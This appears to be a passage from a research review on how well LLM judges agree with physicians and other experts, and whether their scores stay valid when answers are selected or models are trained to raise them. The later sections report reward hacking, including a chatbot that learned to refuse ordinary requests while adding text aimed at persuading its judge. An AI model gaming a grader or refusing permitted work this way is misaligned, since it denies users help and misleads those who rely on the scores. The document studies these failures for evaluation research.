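Qwen3-8B did slightly better than GPT-5.1, which is surprising because Qwen3-8B is much smaller and presumably knows less medicine. GPT-5.1 probably did worse because it is stricter. It marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. Physicians also differ in strictness. In one case, about a patient with diabetes and high blood pressure, they disagreed over whether Claude Opus 4.6's general advice satisfied criteria that asked for specifics, such as when to seek emergency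 care. More medical knowledge wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about how to read a criterion.

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B agreed with the physicians more than they agreed with each other. It may only have learned to give the most common verdict, so this doesn't make it a better judge than a physician. The training answers came from 12 other models but apparently concerned the same 250 cases, so the judge may have learned how physicians apply those particular criteria without learning any medicine.

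GPT-5.1's strictness affects the benchmark's main score, which gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. The researchers chose this threshold because physicians' answers to 285 cases met an average of 10.19 criteria when other physicians marked them. GPT-5.1 marks the models' answers, so if it is equally strict with those, the models are held to a stricter standard than the physicians were. The choice of judge also changes some models' ranks. Across the 11 models, the shares of criteria that GPT-5.1 and the fine-tuned judge marked as met had a rank correlation of 0.791, although GPT-5.2 came first under both.

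### German medical questions

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used flashcards that German medical students study for their state examination. Each card is a statement with one missing term. Five models filled in the gap on 3,800 cards, and physicians and nine judges marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked a core set of 200 cards.

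On the core set, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict (95% interval 0.619 to 0.754). Physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the majority of the other nine. Pairs of physicians averaged only 0.612, so using that figure as the baseline would have made Gemini 3 Flash seem better than a physician.

The judges saw a reference answer, but they still needed enough subject knowledge to recognise the same answer in different words. For instance, the marking guidelines give the example of phylloquinone, which is another name for vitamin K. Gaps in such knowledge may help explain why the two smallest judges, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, reached only 0.327 and 0.444. Small models are also worse at following instructions, which could be another reason.

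Five of the judges had also answered the cards. Four of them accepted their own answers more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. In five of six comparisons, judges also favored answers from another model in their own family. Philipp and colleagues call this evaluator bias, but a judge that is lenient towards all answers would produce the same figures. Subtracting each judge's leniency towards other families' answers would show how much of the difference is favoritism.

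The physicians abstained when they lacked the expertise to mark an answer. Their median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest cards to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two judges closest to the physicians, never abstained, so their verdicts don't show which answers a physician should check. Abstention also makes the comparison slightly unfair to the judges, because the physicians' 0.709 excludes answers they felt unable to mark, while Gemini 3 Flash marked every answer.

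### Lenient judges

A judge can look accurate just because most answers meet most criteria. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) needed a judge to evaluate an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, and compared five candidates with physicians on 6,853 cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Each case is one answer paired with one criterion. Where the physicians agreed with each other, they called the criterion met 85.2% of the time. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

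| | Overall agreement | On met criteria | On unmet criteria | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% | 0.48 |
| Nemotron 253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% | 0.49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% | 0.32 |

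Llama 4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement with physicians, but it marked as met more than half of the criteria that physicians called unmet. In advice to a midwife, an unmet criterion could be a missing warning sign. GPT-5 has the lowest overall agreement and would be the best of the five judges at catching such omissions, but it also marked as unmet 30% of the criteria that physicians called met.

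Kappa doesn't solve the problem, because here it favors the two most lenient judges. The other three have nearly the same balanced accuracy. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because the share of criteria it marked as met was closest to the physicians', at only 3.8 points lower. That is a good reason if the aim is to estimate an average score, but someone screening for dangerous answers might reasonably choose GPT-5.

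### Differences between criteria

A judge can agree with specialists on one criterion but not on another, which an average over all the criteria would hide. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, argue that automated scoring still needs physicians' ratings and a separate validation for each criterion. They calibrated their own judge this way to score second opinions on difficult medical cases.

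In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an LLM judge, a senior ophthalmologist and a medical resident rated 640 answers to questions about eye problems. The table shows the kappas for three criteria.

| | Judge and ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | Ophthalmologist and resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

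The judge agreed with each doctor more than the doctors agreed with each other on accuracy and empathy, but less on completeness. The subject, answers and doctors were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the criteria. To rate completeness, a judge has to think of what the answer should have included, unless the rubric lists it. In Szymanski and colleagues' study, GPT-4 similarly overlooked missing information that the specialists noticed. The doctors also agreed least on completeness, but the judge's kappas fell much further than theirs.

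Whether a judge looks too lenient can also depend on which specialist it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians assessed whether each of 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty, and their agreement was limited (kappa 0.47). All four judges approved more answers than the stricter clinician did. The more lenient clinician approved 70%, and only GPT-5.5 approved clearly more than that, by 14 percentage points.

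### Testing what a judge knows

Agreement seems to depend more on the form of the task than on its subject. With the same method, GPT-4's overall agreement with dietitians differed by only four points from its agreement with psychologists. Within medicine, agreement ranged from a correlation near zero, when judges compared whole answers, to a kappa above 0.9, when they looked for one observable behavior. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, finds that judges come close to clinicians when the criteria describe observable properties. These comparisons are rough because the studies also used different models, answers and specialists.

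None of these studies isolates the judge's knowledge of the subject. Szymanski and colleagues varied the expertise of the human raters but kept the same judge. The fine-tuned judge in ClinConsensus learned from physicians' verdicts, which reflect their strictness as well as their knowledge. The large and small judges in the German study differ in much more than medical knowledge.

To test directly whether a lack of knowledge limits a judge, researchers would train one copy of a model further on medical texts and another on the same amount of legal text, with no scoring examples for either. Both copies would then score medical and legal answers, once with rubrics that state the relevant facts and once with rubrics that only ask whether the answer is correct. Specialists in each field would mark the same answers. If knowledge is the limit, the medical copy should agree more with the specialists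 on medical answers and the legal copy on legal ones, mainly when the rubric leaves the facts out. If the two copies do equally well, their errors more likely come from how strictly they score or how they read the criteria.

The German data allow a version of this test that takes less work, because five of the judges also answered the questions themselves. Researchers could run those judges again without the reference answers and look at the questions that each had answered wrongly. Some questions are hard for every judge, so researchers should compare each judge's marking on these questions with that of judges that had answered them correctly. If the judges that had answered wrongly make more marking errors, and the difference mostly disappears when they get the reference answers back, they lacked the knowledge that the reference answers had been supplying.

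## Do scores stay valid when a model is trained to raise them?

Most of the judges described so far scored answers that nobody had selected or optimized for a high score. But developers also use judges to pick the best of several answers and to train models, and both uses favor answers that the judge overrates. A judge that is accurate on ordinary answers can therefore be much less accurate on answers picked using its scores or written by a model trained to raise them.

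### Choosing the highest score

Suppose that 20 of every 100 answers a model writes are good and 80 are bad. A judge gives the good ones 8 out of 10 and the bad ones 4, except for one of the 80, which gets a 10 because of a flaw the judge rewards. The scores have a correlation of 0.93 with quality, high enough for the judge to pass almost any validation study. The table shows what happens when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

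| Answers to choose from | Average winning score | Winner is good | Winner has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 20% | 1% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 16 | 8.2 | 83% | 15% |
| 64 | 8.9 | 53% | 47% |
| 256 | 9.8 | 8% | 92% |

The score keeps rising, but beyond a certain point the extra choice mostly turns up more flawed answers.

Training can have a stronger effect because it changes what the model writes. Usually, the model writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If one in 100 answers initially has a flaw that the judge scores highly, each reward makes such answers more common, and eventually the model may write little else.

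### Choosing between answers to one question

Even without such a flaw, a judge's scores can correlate highly with the correct scores overall while the judge still picks the worse answer to a question. Suppose two answers to an easy question deserve 8 and 9, and two answers to a hard question deserve 2 and 3. If a judge gives the first pair 9 and 8 and the second pair 3 and 2, the overall correlation is 0.95, but the judge picks the worse answer both times.

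Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Landesberg also calculated how much of the possible gain the judge's choices achieved:

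recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ties were a large part of the problem, because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. On 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, with four answers and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

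When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each set, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the similar answers apart. The reference scores came from an earlier data release and are only a proxy for quality. Landesberg did not train any models, but training usually compares answers to the same question, so a judge that is poor at this comparison probably gives a weak training signal too.

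### Training with reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) tested judges in actual training. It used scores from a reference judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, to represent what the judges were meant to measure. The reference judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges to give the same scores. Non-reasoning judges gave only a score, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. The main reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

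The researchers then used these judges to train three small chatbots on general instructions for up to 1,200 steps. They scored the chatbots' answers to 1,000 new prompts with both the training judge and the reference judge. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha between the training judge and the reference judge, measured before the chatbots were trained.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference judge's scores for the chatbots |
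|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the reference judge's rubrics | 0.897 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Fell late in training |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

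The training judges' own scores rose to high levels in every case, so they could not be used to detect failure. Agreement before training didn't predict the outcome either. The judge with the highest agreement failed, and two judges with agreement of about 0.86 had opposite results. Using a larger non-reasoning judge delayed failure but did not prevent it.

The judges that had learned the reference judge's reasoning were a success by the study's criterion. But when the researchers read more than 100 answers from one of the successful chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text meant to convince a judge that the refusal was correct. The reference scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped, probably when the chatbots found strategies like this. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the reference judge's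 instructions to target it.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. In the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a successor to the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 preferred this small chatbot to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The chatbot ranked above Gemini 2.5 even though it refused requests. Comparing answers directly had helped GPT-5 choose between them, but it did not stop the trick from working here. A chatbot trained with a pairwise reasoning judge scored almost as high as OpenAI's o3, and its answers also contained text aimed at the judge. The chatbots based on Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard-V2, so it is less clear how they got their high reference scores.

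The reference judge was only a stand-in for quality, and chatbots trained with its closest imitations gave answers that it overrated. A second LLM judge is therefore a weak check on the first, even if it comes from another company and uses a different format.

### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

A score can also become misleading even when the judge applies its rubric correctly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated this problem from errors in applying the rubric in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b marking the answers against a rubric. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the marks.

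Every 25 steps, a three-member panel checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Some of this is due to the judge wavering rather than to exploitation. Criteria on which a judge wavers are the most likely to change between checks, and they make up more of the newly met criteria once real improvement slows. HealthBench scores are better evidence because the benchmark played no part in the training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it was still improving at the end of training.

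Even so, when the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's completeness had risen by 1.07, but its factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

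The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% depended on its being correct or leaving something out. This is what Messick called construct underrepresentation, and training makes it worse because it encourages the model to neglect whatever the rubric omits. A more accurate judge can't correct this. The evidence would be stronger if physicians had made the comparison without the rubric, since LLM judges can share biases about length and style.

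### Evidence that cheap judges are good enough

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They trained Qwen3 models on medical questions from HealthBench and legal and financial questions from PRBench. Twelve LLM judges, used in separate runs, marked the answers against rubrics and made whatever errors they normally make. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then scored the trained models on new questions. These are some of the results on hard medical questions, with F1 measuring each judge's agreement with the three reference judges:

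| Training judge | F1 | Score of trained 8B model | Score of trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, worked about as well as any judge used for training. Across all three subjects, 8B models trained with it scored on average 0.010 below those trained with the best judge in each setting. Marking 1,000 tasks with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6. However, Plesner and colleagues chose Gemma after seeing the results, and they didn't train any models with the expensive reference judges.

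These results show that a cheap judge can be good enough, but the subtitle's claim that training is "robust to erroneous rewards" is too broad. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as judges, yet training with one doubled the 8B model's score and training with the other halved it. With LFM2 24B as the judge, the smallest model's answers shrank to about one token. According to the study, very weak judges can harm training.

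It was also unlikely to find the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because the final scores came from the same kind of rubric as the rewards. In the legal and financial runs, answers grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, near the 5,000-token limit. The researchers could not tell whether the extra text was useful, and they ran no dedicated test for exploitation.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

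In an earlier study, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, three of the same researchers (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) deliberately added errors to the reward. They trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs, using automatic tests to supply the reward. For a randomly chosen share of problems, they reversed every test result for the whole group of answers. Training without these errors raised the average score from 0.487 to 0.890. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890, though the uncertainty allows for a loss of several points. With 30% reversed, it was two points lower, and with 40%, it dropped substantially.

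The arithmetic explains this tolerance. Let A be an answer's advantage, meaning how far its reward is above the group's average, adjusted for the group's spread. Reversing the results turns A into −A. If this happens with probability p, then

average advantage = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.20, the average is 0.6 × A. The signal is weaker but is still in the right direction, and more training can make up for much of the loss. At p = 0.50, the signal disappears.

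Unlike random errors, errors that depend on the answer can let a model raise its score by getting worse. Take the biology judge from earlier, which passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If its errors are random, a good answer scores 0.90 on average and a bad one 0.20, so a model raises its score by improving. Now suppose the 20% of bad answers it passes all share a feature, and it always passes bad answers with that feature. Its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, but those bad answers now score 1.00, more than the average good answer, so a model that learns to give them in place of good answers can raise its score.

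Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems with known answers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers had the same effect, even when the checker rejected every answer in English; the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. Accepting wrong answers did more harm when they shared a feature that the models could learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, gives the final accuracies as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the rewarded feature was harmless, and 0.6% when it encouraged bad working.

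A checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much damage it did. One comparison used two versions of a checker, one that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, probably because it taught the models to aim too high or too low. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that a model first exploited the flaw with the highest product of how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it.

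Gupta and Joshi conclude that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur, which reconciles most of the conflicting findings. Their evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics. LLM judges' errors often depend on surface features and on who wrote the answer, so training's tolerance of random errors is weak evidence that training with an LLM judge is safe. When Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye replaced the automatic tests with LLM judges, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each.

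### An independent measure of quality

To show that a higher score reflects higher quality, developers need a measure that wasn't used in training and doesn't share the judge's errors. This can be an answer key in mathematics or, in programming, a more thorough set of tests that the model was never rewarded for passing. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting such a measure alongside the training reward, as well as the judge's error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training.

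Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the researchers calculate how likely it would have been to write them without it. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. However, it measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric leaves out.

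For medical advice, physicians could compare the model's answers to the same 200 new questions from before, midway through and after training. They would not see the rubric or know which version wrote each answer. For each pair, they would choose the answer they would prefer a patient to receive and mark any false or unsafe claims. With 200 pairs, the margin of error for the share of pairs in which they prefer the later answer is about seven percentage points. If that share is clearly above half and false claims have not increased, the higher score reflects better advice.

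If the physicians prefer the earlier answers, a second group could mark some of the later ones against the rubric. If the second group marks criteria as unmet that the judge marked as met, the judge's marking is the problem. If they agree with the judge's marks, the rubric is probably missing something the first group cared about.

The physicians' choices would no longer be independent if the developer trained the model on them, as OpenAI trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up clicks. Using the choices to pick the best of 50 versions would cause a milder form of this problem, because part of the winner's lead would be due to luck. The final comparison therefore needs new questions and, ideally, different physicians.
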